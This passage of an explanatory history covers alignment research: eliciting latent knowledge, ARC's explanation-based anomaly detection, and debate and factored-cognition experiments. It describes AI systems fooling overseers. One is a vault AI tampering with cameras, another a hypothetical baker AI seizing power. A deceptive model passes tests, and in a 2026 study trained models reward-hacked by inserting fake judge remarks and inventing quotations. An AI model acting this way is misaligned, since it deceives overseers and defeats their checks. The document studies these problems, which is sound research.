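Christiano and colleagues first tried to improve the labels. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the other people watching, and then say what had really happened. If the operator exploits a weakness in the camera software that the observers don't think of, a reporter that simulates the observers gives wrong answers in training. But a reporter that simulates a more thorough person, who checks every weakness a person could discover, still answers correctly. It fails only when the vault's AI exploits a weakness that no person could have thought of.

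### Granting amplification everything

The obvious remedy is to help people understand more, as iterated amplification was supposed to do. Christiano and colleagues assumed for the sake of argument that amplification, debate or recursive reward modeling had succeeded completely. People would then have assistants that did science and described their results honestly, as far as their abilities and resources allowed. With their help, the vault's operator could learn previously unknown physics, stage attacks that used it, and label the results correctly.

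Even so, the researchers found a possible failure. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, makes many small adjustments to the network's numbers to reduce its errors. It may acquire some knowledge with much less computation than people and their assistants would need to reach it by reasoning in steps that people understand. Their example was AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A system that could also explain why each protein folds as it does might take far more computation to train.

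Suppose the vault's AI has learned about an obscure effect in transistors that can corrupt the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless. The assistants could discover the effect, but only with many times the computation used to train the AI. If the developers don't have that much computation, the training cases won't include deliberate attacks of this kind. A reporter that simulates the best-informed person available to the developers will then answer every training question correctly, but will miss the theft when the AI exploits the effect.

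This is the inaccessible-information argument in terms of resources. It applies even if humans could understand the hidden fact, as long as finding it through amplification takes too many resources. Christiano and colleagues did not show that such facts are common, or that any real system had used one. They noted that a defender could answer by showing that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can, but they did not see how to show this.

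Imitative generalization was supposed to close this gap, because it searches for useful hypotheses with the same efficient procedure. But the best hypotheses may leave out the concepts that people care about, a problem the researchers called an ontology mismatch. A person thinks of the diamond as one object that is in the vault or in a robber's bag. A predictor might instead record what occupies every point in space, and a fairly simple rule could recover the diamond's location. In a worse case, the predictor's internal quantities correspond to nothing that people recognize. Someone given the whole model could then forecast the video but not find out whether the diamond was still there.

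Christiano had come to the problem through this failure. He started with the worry that training might produce a capable system with its own goals, and he hoped to use imitative generalization to learn what such a system knew without building it. But if the system's goals concerned something like what the camera showed, even people who had its knowledge might be unable to tell whether its plans were dangerous.

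Better labels were not enough, so the researchers looked for a property of the human simulator that training could penalize. Each idea had some appeal, but the researchers could describe a case in which it failed.

| What training would penalize | Why this might favor honesty | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Translating a few facts may be simpler than simulating a person | Translation becomes complex when the predictor is very large |
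| Computing time | The honest reporter can reuse the predictor's work | Simulating a person may still be cheaper |
| Relying on late stages of the prediction | The predictor works out the theft before it works out the final video | The reporter may see early on that people will be fooled |
| Working with many different predictors | An honest translation fits one predictor, but a human simulator needs only the video | The human simulator can give nonsense answers unless it recognizes the expected predictor |
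| Inconsistent answers | True answers should fit together | A dishonest reporter may learn to pass the consistency checks |

Christiano and colleagues were less sure of their arguments against the time and consistency penalties. They thought a cleverly chosen set of training questions might still give honesty a large enough advantage.

### Why one bad case was enough

The report presents Christiano's search for failures as a game between a builder, who proposes a training strategy, and a breaker, who tells a story in which it fails. The story can be unlikely, as long as it is coherent and the model in it gives a plainly wrong answer to a simple question despite having the knowledge to answer correctly. The builder can then challenge the story or propose another strategy.

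Christiano and colleagues had two main reasons for this strict standard. A strategy that works on systems of about human ability might fail soon afterward, leaving too little time to find another. The game also let them test many ideas on paper in the time an experiment would need to test one. In a later description of the method, the Alignment Research Center acknowledged that the method may completely miss strategies that exploit structure in realistic machine-learning models.

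By this standard, iterated amplification no longer counted as a complete solution, even on the researchers' assumption that it worked as intended. The ELK report gives a reason to look beyond amplification, but little evidence about how well amplification would work on the next systems developers build. The report also describes a more optimistic view, in which people use debate or recursive reward modeling to train weaker AI systems safely, and those systems then help solve the harder problem.

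The same standard had led Christiano to decide against recursive reward modeling. In the SmartVault example, judging results after the fact is dangerous because a successful theft can leave a result that looks good. Christiano would have added a check of each plan before it was carried out, but a dangerous plan that looked harmless could still pass.

Amplification remained part of his longer-term plan. The researchers imagined an AI called Cakey that is trained to bake cakes and eventually seizes power to force people to give every cake a perfect score. Instead of building Cakey, engineers would use imitative generalization and amplification to search for instructions that an assisted person could follow to bake equally good cakes. The best instructions might be as opaque as "Run this physics simulation, it's great", so the engineers would use a solution to ELK to translate what the simulation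 implied into human terms. The assisted person would then score possible futures, and a reward model would learn those scores to train a safer baker.

The plan is very speculative, but it helps clarify what Christiano had given up. In December 2021, he and his coauthors still planned to use an amplified overseer and distill its judgments. But they no longer thought this was enough, and had shifted their own work to the part they considered harder.

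### The Alignment Research Center

According to Longterm Wiki, Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in April 2021, a few months after leaving OpenAI. ARC did theoretical research and later added a separate group that tested AI models for dangerous capabilities. Barnes worked on these tests after she stopped researching debate. GreaterWrong's index of posts, *alignment research center*, lists her March 2023 article about ARC's tests of GPT-4 and Claude. The group later became an independent organization, METR. Christiano and Barnes, who had developed the obfuscated-arguments problem, had both left debate and amplification for other work.

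In the ELK report, Christiano and colleagues expected significant progress by the end of 2022, either toward a solution or toward a clear understanding of why the problem was hard. Christiano gave about a 50 percent chance that a worst-case solution existed, and a 25 percent chance of major progress within a year. On 31 December 2021, he posted counterexamples to some proposed solutions. ARC offered prizes for new strategies in early 2022 and rewarded dozens of entries, but none solved the problem.

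ARC then turned from training a reporter to finding formal explanations of what a network does. In the SmartVault, the camera normally shows a diamond because there is a diamond in the room. If researchers could explain mathematically how the predictor comes to forecast that image, they could check whether the same explanation holds in a new case. A forecast that depended on a fake screen would have a different explanation and would be flagged, even if nobody had translated the predictor's concepts into words. ARC called this mechanistic anomaly detection. It described its research as trying to combine mechanistic interpretability, which studies a network's internal workings, with formal verification, which proves that a system has some property.

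Iterated amplification relied on people to approve each step, but ARC did not expect people to understand its explanations. The explanations could be mathematical objects as large as the network itself, found by an automatic search during training. This approach avoids having to divide hard questions into pieces that people can judge, but it requires a precise definition of a good explanation and a way to find one without too much computation.

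### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi worked on this agenda at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) from October 2023 to January 2025 and left with serious doubts about it. In 2025, with ARC's support, he published a series of posts on the obstacles he saw, and ARC announced them on its site. He cautioned that he had never fully understood how Christiano and Xu saw the whole plan.

Matolcsi worried most about facts that a network simply learns from its data. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because those words often appear together. The full explanation lies in American history, and ARC could not hope to find it inside the network. The search would have to accept some such facts without explanation. But if it also accepted without explanation that the model behaves well when asked to, it would miss a model that was only pretending. Matolcsi saw no clear way to separate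 facts that need an explanation from those that do not.

Explaining too much could be just as damaging. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth but has no theory connecting them. A search that rewards deeper explanations might use its computing power to rediscover Newton's law of gravity, which the model never used. The search could then need far more computing power than training the model did, and run out before it found any signs of deception. Like iterated amplification, ARC's plan had to be competitive, and Matolcsi did not see how it would be.

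He also thought some good explanations had to refer to goals. People who don't know where each item in a shop came from still expect to find food there, because the employees are competent and want to stock the shelves. Similarly, one could explain why the SmartVault's camera shows a diamond by saying that a competent AI is trying to make it show one. That would be true whether the AI protected the diamond or tampered with the camera, so the explanation would not distinguish the two cases.

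Matolcsi believed that ARC's leaders usually gave the ambitious version of the plan a 10 to 20 percent chance of success, but he put the chance much lower. He still thought the work might produce useful techniques. One ARC researcher replied that some valuable goals might not depend on facts learned from data, but after further discussion conceded that any realistic application would have to deal with such facts.

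### Estimates that beat sampling

ARC's agenda became more concrete after Matolcsi left. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, says that ELK had made sense as philosophy but was hard to turn into experiments on current models. In the year before that visit, ARC had reorganized its work around the matching sampling principle. The principle is that researchers can estimate a network's average behavior from its internal structure at least as accurately as by running it on random inputs with the same amount of computation. It applies to a typical network of a given design with random weights.

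*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, explains the difference with a problem about prime factors. Each whole number up to 2³⁰, about 1.07 billion, scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. The problem is to find the average score. Someone who samples 1,000 numbers and gets a total of +40 would estimate 40/1,000 = 0.04, assuming that the other numbers resemble the sample.

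ARC's kind of estimate starts from an argument instead. If there is no reason to expect more even counts than odd ones, the average should be about zero. If the scores are also unrelated to one another, learning 1,000 of them reveals nothing about the rest. The new estimate is therefore 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. The argument could be wrong, but ARC hopes that whenever such an argument fails, it fails for a reason that researchers can find and use to correct the estimate.

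A deceptive model could behave well on every input that its developers try, so ARC doesn't want to assume that it will behave well on the rest. With a good enough estimate of how often a model would cause a catastrophe, developers could train the model to lower that estimate without observing a catastrophe. For some simple networks with random weights, ARC has a method that beats sampling by tracking statistical properties of the inputs through the network layer by layer. ARC also set up a public competition to improve its methods for random networks.

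Trained networks are much harder because training gives them structure that the basic estimate misses. ARC plans to record each new structure as it forms during training and use the record to improve the estimate. The ARC researcher wrote that "we don't have a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand". Mechanistic anomaly detection was mostly on hold, and the researcher did not know how it would work. ARC had also spent very little time on choosing what behavior to reward.

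Like OpenAI's toy experiments of 2018, ARC's results with random networks support one part of a plan in a setting that omits the plan's main difficulty. OpenAI used a program to divide questions instead of people, who might do it badly, and ARC has succeeded mostly with untrained networks.

### Christiano's return in 2026

Christiano left ARC to work for the US government. In April 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, which the government later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he said he would spend most of the next six months on ARC's research while continuing to advise governments and AI developers, including one day a week at the Center.

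The essay does not mention iterated amplification or scalable oversight by name. The closest passage is about research on preventing malicious behavior, which includes monitoring AI systems and changing their training so that it does not reward attempts to take control. Christiano wrote that even optimists expect these methods to fail once people who rely on untrusted advice can no longer recognize malicious behavior when someone points it out. He thought nobody knew when that would happen. People might also become unable to tell an AI assistant's real warnings from false alarms.

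This limit applies to debate and to critiques written by AI, since both rely on people to recognize a problem once an AI has described it. It would apply to amplification too if the helpers were untrustworthy. Christiano still called current alignment research great and thought it made sense for many people to work on it. He gave a 20 to 30 percent chance that, before AI became broadly superhuman, existing methods would break down, meaning that developers could no longer get competitive work from an AI system without it taking over.

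Christiano therefore thought it more likely than not that existing methods could work in principle. In a comment he added that developers were not making full use of them, and that AI might still take over because of poor implementation. He considered this one of the main arguments against working on projects like ARC's. He chose to work on a neglected backup plan, so his move is only weak evidence against amplification as a method for the near future.

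In a 2016 essay, Christiano had argued for preparing to align AI built with familiar methods. Looking back, he thought he had focused too much on inventing new training methods and undervalued scientific understanding. He now believed the large majority of alignment work should go toward understanding, with a little effort reserved for the most promising new methods.

ARC's plan assumes that everything a computation does has a good explanation, and that finding an explanation for a network's behavior is not much harder than training the network to behave that way. Christiano thought the first assumption was very likely true and gave the second less than even odds. He estimated a 10 percent chance that ARC would reach its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI made its researchers unnecessary. Counting smaller benefits too, he thought ARC's work over the next few years might reduce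 a 20 percent risk of AI takeover to 19.6 percent.

He also told Matolcsi that ARC no longer accepted any fact about a purely computational system as unexplained. If a chess program is 96.2 percent less likely to win after losing its queen, ARC should be able to derive that figure from the program and the rules, more accurately than by playing the same program many times. ARC would take as given only simple facts about data from the outside world, such as "Obama" following "Barack". "This model always behaves nicely" would not qualify, because it is about as complicated as the model itself. Christiano also thought ARC no longer had to decide which details to devote its limited resources to, because a single explanation would cover all the structure the model had learned.

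This reply makes the boundary Matolcsi asked for much clearer, but it requires more from the explanations. Christiano acknowledged that the change moves the difficulty to an earlier stage and that ARC could not yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks. He said it would be a huge milestone to explain the models in AlgZoo, ARC's collection of tiny networks trained on simple tasks, one of which has only 432 parameters, or adjustable numbers. A reader claimed to have done so but had kept the supporting code private.

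Christiano thought one advantage of the bolder claims was that they are easier to prove wrong. Iterated amplification never had a deadline for finding out whether it would fail, but he thought there was a significant chance that ARC would find out within 6 to 12 months if its approach failed.

Even success at explaining networks would leave part of the original ELK problem unsolved. An accurate estimator could give the chance that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated, but an AI might take over in a way that no investigation would reveal. To cover that case, researchers need a way to refer to the diamond itself and not only to evidence of it. Christiano suggested defining the diamond's presence as the property that causes certain patterns in what people observe. He had some ideas about why this should work, but said they were "far from a complete story".

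## Debate as the branch that kept its researchers, 2019 to 2026

While Christiano worked on eliciting latent knowledge, other researchers continued to work on debate. Geoffrey Irving pursued it at OpenAI, then at DeepMind, and then in the British government. In August 2026, Google DeepMind published an experiment that used debate to train a language model. Work on debate continued even though debate uses the same tree of subquestions as amplification, and even though Barnes and Christiano had first found obfuscated arguments in debates.

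### One path through the tree

In a tree with three branches per question and five levels below the root question, a debate takes the judge through only six of the 364 questions. The share of questions the judge sees shrinks as the tree gets deeper, and with ten levels it is eleven of 88,573.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) give an example from software. One AI system writes a large change to a program, and another reviews it. The reviewer says that one function returns the wrong value. The first system traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes a step that relies on an outside library. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company runs a different version. A person can check which version the company runs without reading the rest of the code.

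The comparison of 364 with six slightly overstates debate's advantage, because distillation means amplification doesn't have to expand its whole tree either. But the person in amplification then has to trust answers from levels that nobody has inspected. A debate continues until it reaches a claim small enough to check, and an opponent with a reason to find mistakes helps choose which claims it examines along the way.

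The two methods also train their models differently. In its original form, amplification needs the person and the helpers to write a good answer for the model to imitate, while debate needs only a winner, which reinforcement learning can use as a reward. Companies that already used RLHF had most of what they needed for this. A debater can also find methods that its judge would never have thought of, and researchers can easily test part of the idea by having two models argue and measuring whether a judge becomes more accurate. These advantages probably helped debate outlast amplification, though the difference in training was not absolute, since Christiano had long expected amplification to use rewards too.

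### Irving and Barnes

Debate also had a steadier group of people behind it. Irving recounts in *Why I joined AISI* that he led the Reflection Team at OpenAI and later the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind. He then took his first government job, at the UK AI Safety Institute, which became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. As its chief scientist he continued to publish on debate, and an index of his posts lists the announcement of prover-estimator debate on 17 June 2025. He later left for family reasons and co-founded Resolution, which researches how to align AI systems far more capable than people.

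Barnes, whom Irving had hired at OpenAI, later moved to testing models for dangerous capabilities. She kept some contact with debate research, since Brown-Cohen and colleagues thank her for probing the main assumption of their 2025 proof.

Her departure is weak evidence against debate. She and Christiano had concluded that theory and machine-learning experiments were more promising than further debates between people, and other researchers went on to do that work. At Google DeepMind, Jonah Brown-Cohen worked on the theory and on the 2026 training experiment. Rohin Shah, who had defended factored cognition against Wentworth, co-authored the experiment. Debate therefore did not depend on one person staying in one job, whereas amplification nearly had.

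### Limiting the work of honest debaters

The original theory of debate hid the problem of obfuscated arguments, because a debater with unlimited computing power can always locate a flaw.

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras set two goals for a more realistic version of debate. A model defending the correct answer should need little more computation than solving the problem takes, and the number of human judgments should stay fixed as problems get longer. If a model drafts a contract, for example, a person would read the same small number of sentences whether the contract had ten pages or a thousand. The researchers proved that suitable rules exist in several settings, including one where human judgments are partly random.

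The rules avoid obfuscated arguments by giving up the step-by-step descent through a tree. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later explained that a debater has to write out the full argument in a form that people can judge. Whoever wrote the software change would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, so that the documentation already answers any plausible criticism.

This saves the person's time but not the model's, so doubly-efficient debate stays within the limit on argument length that Barnes and Christiano identified.

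### Prover-estimator debate

The 2025 proposal, prover-estimator debate, brought the tree back and changed the opponent's task. One debater, the prover, builds the argument. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each step is to be true, whereas the opponent in ordinary debate must say which step is wrong.

1. The prover says whether a claim is true, and the estimator gives a probability that it is.
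2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together. These imply a new probability for the original claim.
4. The prover gains points if the new probability differs from the old one in the predicted direction and loses points if it differs in the other direction. The estimator's score is the reverse.
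5. The prover picks a subclaim, and the debaters repeat the process with it. At the bottom of the tree, a person judges the last claim, and the prover's final reward depends on how far the estimator was from that judgment.

Apart from a multiplier that changes with each round, the prover's average reward in a round is

a × (new probability − old probability),

where a is +1 if the prover said "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". Suppose the estimator gives a false claim a probability of 0.9, and the prover calls that too high. If the estimator's probabilities for the subclaims then imply only 0.4, the prover earns −1 × (0.4 − 0.9) = 0.5.

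Suppose a dishonest prover defends a false claim with three subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. In ordinary debate, the opponent would have to guess. If the prover hid the flaw this way at all five levels, an opponent choosing at random would reach the false claim at the bottom in only one debate out of 243. The estimator can instead say that one of the three subclaims is false, with each equally likely. This is all that either debater knows, so the prover has no error to point out. Each further level divides the probability by three, so at the bottom the estimator gives any one claim a 1 in 243 chance of being false. If the prover picks a claim that turns out to be true, the estimator was off by only 0.4 percentage points, and the prover earns almost nothing.

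An honest prover also needs protection, because a dishonest estimator can make the same move. Suppose a conclusion depends on 100 true subclaims. The estimator can say that exactly one is false and give each a 99 percent chance of being true. Together, these estimates imply that the conclusion is certainly false, but each probability is only one percentage point off, so the prover gains very little by exposing the error. A judge cannot distinguish this honest argument from an obfuscated one, so the rules reject both.

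Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the honest argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever the probability of misjudging each subclaim is at most ε, the probability that the conclusion changes is at most ρ × ε. The argument with 100 necessary subclaims has ρ = 100, because a 1 percent chance of misjudging each one can overturn the conclusion every time.

An argument that rests on plenty of independent evidence does much better. Suppose two-thirds of all studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies do. To remove that majority, errors must overturn one-sixth of all studies, or one-quarter of the favorable ones. If errors always hit a random quarter of the favorable studies, each favorable study is wrong with probability 1/4, and the majority disappears with probability 1. The second probability is four times the first, so ρ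 is 4, whether there are a dozen studies or a thousand.

Stability also determines how long training takes. With q subclaims at each of d levels, ordinary recursive debate may need about qᵈ debates to expose a well-hidden flaw, while prover-estimator debate needs on the order of ρᵈ to get a useful signal. For an argument with twelve subclaims at each step, five levels and ρ = 4, these figures are 12⁵ = 248,832 and 4⁵ = 1,024. If a five-level argument has three subclaims at each step and all of them must hold, ρ is 3 and both figures are 3⁵ = 243, so there is no gain.

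The estimator may also need a lot of computation, because it has to assign probabilities to every combination of true and false subclaims. The proven upper bound on this computation includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims per step. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about 69 billion for twelve. A trained model might need far less computation, but the proof guarantees efficiency only when each step has few subclaims, and an argument gains most from stability when it draws on many.

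### What the proof leaves open

The assumption of stability affects usefulness more than safety. If a dishonest prover offers an unstable argument, a suitable estimator can still win on average. But the rules also reject honest provers who know the right answer but can support it only with a delicate argument. Mathematical proofs are one example, since a single wrong step can invalidate the whole proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that software could check mathematical subclaims while debate handled the rest. They do not know how many important questions have stable arguments, or whether different rules could remove the need for the assumption.

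The original version of the paper also contained a mistake in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Three researchers who joined as authors found and fixed it, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026.

The proof also applies more to debates between ideal players than to training. It shows that a good estimator exists by describing a procedure that would construct one, but nobody can run the procedure because each step requires the right answers. A second theorem shows that the prover answers almost every question correctly once both players have settled into strategies that neither can improve much, but it does not show that training will lead them to such strategies. The guarantee holds on average across questions, not for each one, and it assumes the person at the bottom of the tree judges correctly.

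Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, modelled debaters who have to learn without knowing how the judge decides. The debaters see a question, propose an answer, argue and receive a verdict, but never learn the true answer. The researchers constructed cases in which two opposing debaters cannot learn to answer correctly, although two cooperating debaters can do so after a fixed number of mistakes.

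Errors by the judge can also cause disproportionately many mistakes by the learner. In some of these cases, a learner with a perfect judge makes d mistakes in total, but if the judge is wrong in k rounds, every learner makes on the order of d × k mistakes. In ordinary online learning, a good learner's error rate approaches the error rate of its feedback, but here it may stay several times higher. These examples are specially constructed, so they do not show that typical debates go wrong this way, but they rule out a general guarantee that debate tolerates a few bad verdicts.

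Lechner and colleagues also expect an AI system's main advantage over people to be knowledge it has learned about the world, whereas most debate theory assumes it will be greater computing power. This raises Christiano's concern about inaccessible information again, because the honest prover in the 2025 proof must be able to divide a conclusion into subclaims, answer each correctly and end with something a person can judge. A programmer's unexplained sense that some code will be hard to maintain does not meet those conditions.

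Other theorists have tried to remove the opponent. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops methods for a single AI system to prove an answer to a checker that has much less computing power, including when parts of the proof depend on human judgment.

### When a debate helps the judge

The early experiments with language were discouraging. In 2022 Parrish and colleagues tested short debates on questions about long texts, using human debaters and judges. Neither one nor two turns of argument made the judges significantly more accurate.

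Later researchers got better results by giving the debaters a text that the judge could not see. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. In 2023 Michael and colleagues found that debate between skilled people beat consultancy, but debate between copies of GPT-4 did not help. In 2024 Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges, and that judges did better when the debaters were more persuasive. The same year, a Google DeepMind team led by Zachary Kenton tested debate on tasks such as mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge could see all the material. On those tasks, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

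*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that some of debate's gains when the text is hidden from the judge may have come from finding evidence. A debater who quotes the right passage gives the judge something new to read, much as the experts did in Ought's film-review experiment. This is useful, but it doesn't show that debate helps a judge assess reasoning the judge can already see.

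Consultancy was also easy to beat, because researchers assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many judges in the human consultancies made mistakes because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. An opponent who could reveal that evidence would have helped.

Elasky and colleagues designed a fairer comparison. A stronger model wrote an answer it favored, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In the consultancy version, the stronger model also defended its answer. In the debate version, a critic could agree or disagree. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with answers that software could check. The researchers scored judges on how well they recognized both correct and incorrect answers.

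| Debater | Judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 points, not significant |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points, not significant |

In the three successful pairs, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. Most of the benefit came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. In the other two pairs, critic and judge were about equally good at spotting errors, and the judge tended to report the critic's opinion without checking it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the successful pairs were also the most capable. One of the gains fell from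 14.0 to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

Removing the rebuttals, which were supposed to lead the judge down the tree of arguments, made no measurable difference. A single criticism of the answer gave the judge most of the benefit.

The best recent evidence on human judges comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), which collected judgments from 507 people across five experiments on unfamiliar science and technology. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements in three turns of up to 100 words each, and neither had a secret text. About half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

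Reading a debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Consultancy did not help; accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. The improvement from debate was statistically significant, but judges were choosing between a true statement and a false one, so guessing would have given 50 percent. Barnes and Christiano's team had wanted judges to be right more than 90 percent of the time, though on different questions and with longer debates.

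Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions the debaters had not discussed, but the rise in accuracy on those questions, from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, was not statistically significant (p = 1.0). Combining several people's judgments by weighted voting worked better, raising group accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent.

AI judges benefited less reliably from debate. Without prompting about prior beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, a drop just short of statistical significance. These judges already knew most of the answers, so debate could correct fewer errors and mislead them on more questions.

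*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that models persuaded judges more often when defending positions they already favored, which is encouraging for honesty. But when debaters took turns, the second speaker had a significant advantage, so the format can also affect who wins. Because the questions were subjective, the experiment could not measure whether the judges reached the truth.

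### Training models by debate

All these experiments tested judges, but debate was meant to train the debaters. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate to train a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged its answers. The researchers knew the correct answers but kept them out of the debate training, so they could measure when the model was reward hacking, or earning rewards for wrong work.

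In the debate version, a single model learned both to write solutions as the generator and to attack them as the critic. The judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If six of the eight votes favored the generator, it received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. For comparison, another copy of the model learned as a generator with the same judge but no critic.

Without a critic, the generator soon learned to manipulate the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions contained remarks written as if they came from the judge or the critic. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the judge remained much better at recognizing wrong answers.

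The generator's accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent with debate and 72.6 percent without it. A model trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45.

A difference of two points is small, and it comes from four training runs with debate and three without. It matters more that accuracy with debate stayed near its peak as training continued. On tasks without an answer key, developers cannot tell when accuracy has begun to fall, so they need a method that does not depend on stopping training at the right moment.

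The critic could manipulate the judge too. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favored length. The researchers restored the balance by limiting criticisms to 150 words, which also left less room to explain a subtle error. They think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them. Instructions did not help much, since a critic told to be an honest broker became just as combative as one told to attack.

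When the researchers weakened the judge further, the critic began inventing quotations and falsely accusing the generator of misreading problems. Letting the generator reply made the judge more reliable and improved the generator's accuracy. Rebuttals may therefore matter during training, even though they added nothing in Elasky and colleagues' tests of finished models. Kenton and colleagues also describe a similar experiment by another group, in which debate raised accuracy but the critic increasingly won with spurious criticisms.

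This is the strongest evidence so far that debate can improve training, but it comes from mathematics problems, which have definite answers, and the judge considered only whether the final answer was right. A persuasive mistake may be much harder to expose on a question of policy or research strategy.

### How much of amplification's problem remains

In theory, debate has reduced the problem of obfuscated arguments. Prover-estimator debate lets an honest opponent win without finding the hidden flaw, provided the conclusion has enough independent support. If the conclusion depends on every step, the protocol rejects it to protect the judge, even if it is true. Amplification has no estimator to express doubt, so a person combining the helpers' answers may accept a false conclusion without warning.

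The experiments have not yet tested this improvement, because they involve only a few turns of argument about a complete answer, with no deep tree in which to hide a flaw. Their most consistent success, a critic that points out errors to a weaker judge, is closer to OpenAI's critique experiment of 2022 than to a debate that descends through five levels. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving said that current models can reason back and forth for only a few steps before their accuracy breaks down. We can infer little from such short exchanges about the long debates that the theory describes.

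Debate has done less to address inaccessible information, because it can draw out only evidence that a model can state and a person can check.

Irving considers even the problem of obfuscated arguments unsolved. More than a year after he and his coauthors announced prover-estimator debate, he told 80,000 Hours, "We don't have a good solution to this problem", and added that any method of this kind, including amplification, might run into it as AI systems surpass people. Such methods are one of Resolution's six initial research areas.

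## Splitting tasks among language models, 2022 to 2026

Factored cognition requires answering the whole tree of subquestions, whereas debate follows only one branch. Ought had needed people to answer the subquestions, but by 2022 a language model could read one, answer it and pass the answer back.

In 2023 Christiano and a critic disagreed about how much this would help. Christiano had argued in a published essay that sharing information about what language models can and cannot do reduces the risks of AI. He included information about agents, which are programs that call a language model repeatedly to carry out a task. He thought better agents could be good for safety because developers build them from parts that each do something people can understand.

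The critic replied in the comments that dividing tasks in this way hardly ever improved performance. They distinguished factored cognition from prompting a model to think more productively, and knew of no task, except perhaps a contrived one, where splitting up the work beat good prompting. Auto-GPT, a much-discussed program that delegated parts of a goal to further model calls, did not work. The critic expected developers to train agents end to end instead, using reinforcement learning in complicated environments, and thought this approach would not produce anything easy to audit.

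Another participant offered Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft by writing code, as a counterexample. Its creators had tested it with parts removed and found that the parts mattered. The critic accepted the example but suspected that a company with full access to the model would rely mostly on training.

Christiano's main evidence was that models do much better when they write out their reasoning before answering, a practice called chain of thought. He believed they had learned this by copying human reasoning. He was less sure about dividing the work further, and gave a 50 percent chance that "context-hiding decomposition", in which each helper sees only its own part, would obviously improve performance by about as much as chain of thought does. He had no strong view on more complex decompositions "unless context length is a serious limitation", meaning that the input is too long for a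 model to handle at once.

These forecasts can be checked by comparing splitting with chain of thought, on short questions and on long inputs.

### Short questions

Anthropic made the comparison for short questions the same year. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested a close relative of Claude 1.3 on 1,200 multiple-choice questions. One was whether The Shins formed before Paramore. A model can split this into two subquestions, about when each band formed, and compare the answers, 1996 and 2004.

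The model was right 79.7 percent of the time when it answered directly after seeing worked examples. Chain of thought raised this to 86.0 percent. When the model wrote subquestions and answers in one continuous text, it scored 85.6 percent. In the factored version, separate calls answered the subquestions without seeing the original question, and a final call combined their answers. This version scored 81.8 percent.

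Chain of thought therefore gained 6.3 points over direct answers, and factored decomposition gained 2.1. Writing subquestions barely lowered accuracy by itself, but isolating the helpers lowered it by 3.8 points. On elementary science questions, the factored version scored 85.7 percent, below the 88.0 percent for direct answering. The model sometimes wrote subquestions that could not be answered without the missing context, then repeated them instead of rewording them. Players in Ought's relay had similar trouble leaving tasks that a stranger could continue.

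Poor examples probably don't explain the loss, because Radhakrishnan and colleagues originally chose the example questions for the factored version. They did not train the model to divide questions, and they thought training might reduce the loss. But for one model with careful prompts, the critic was right about short questions.

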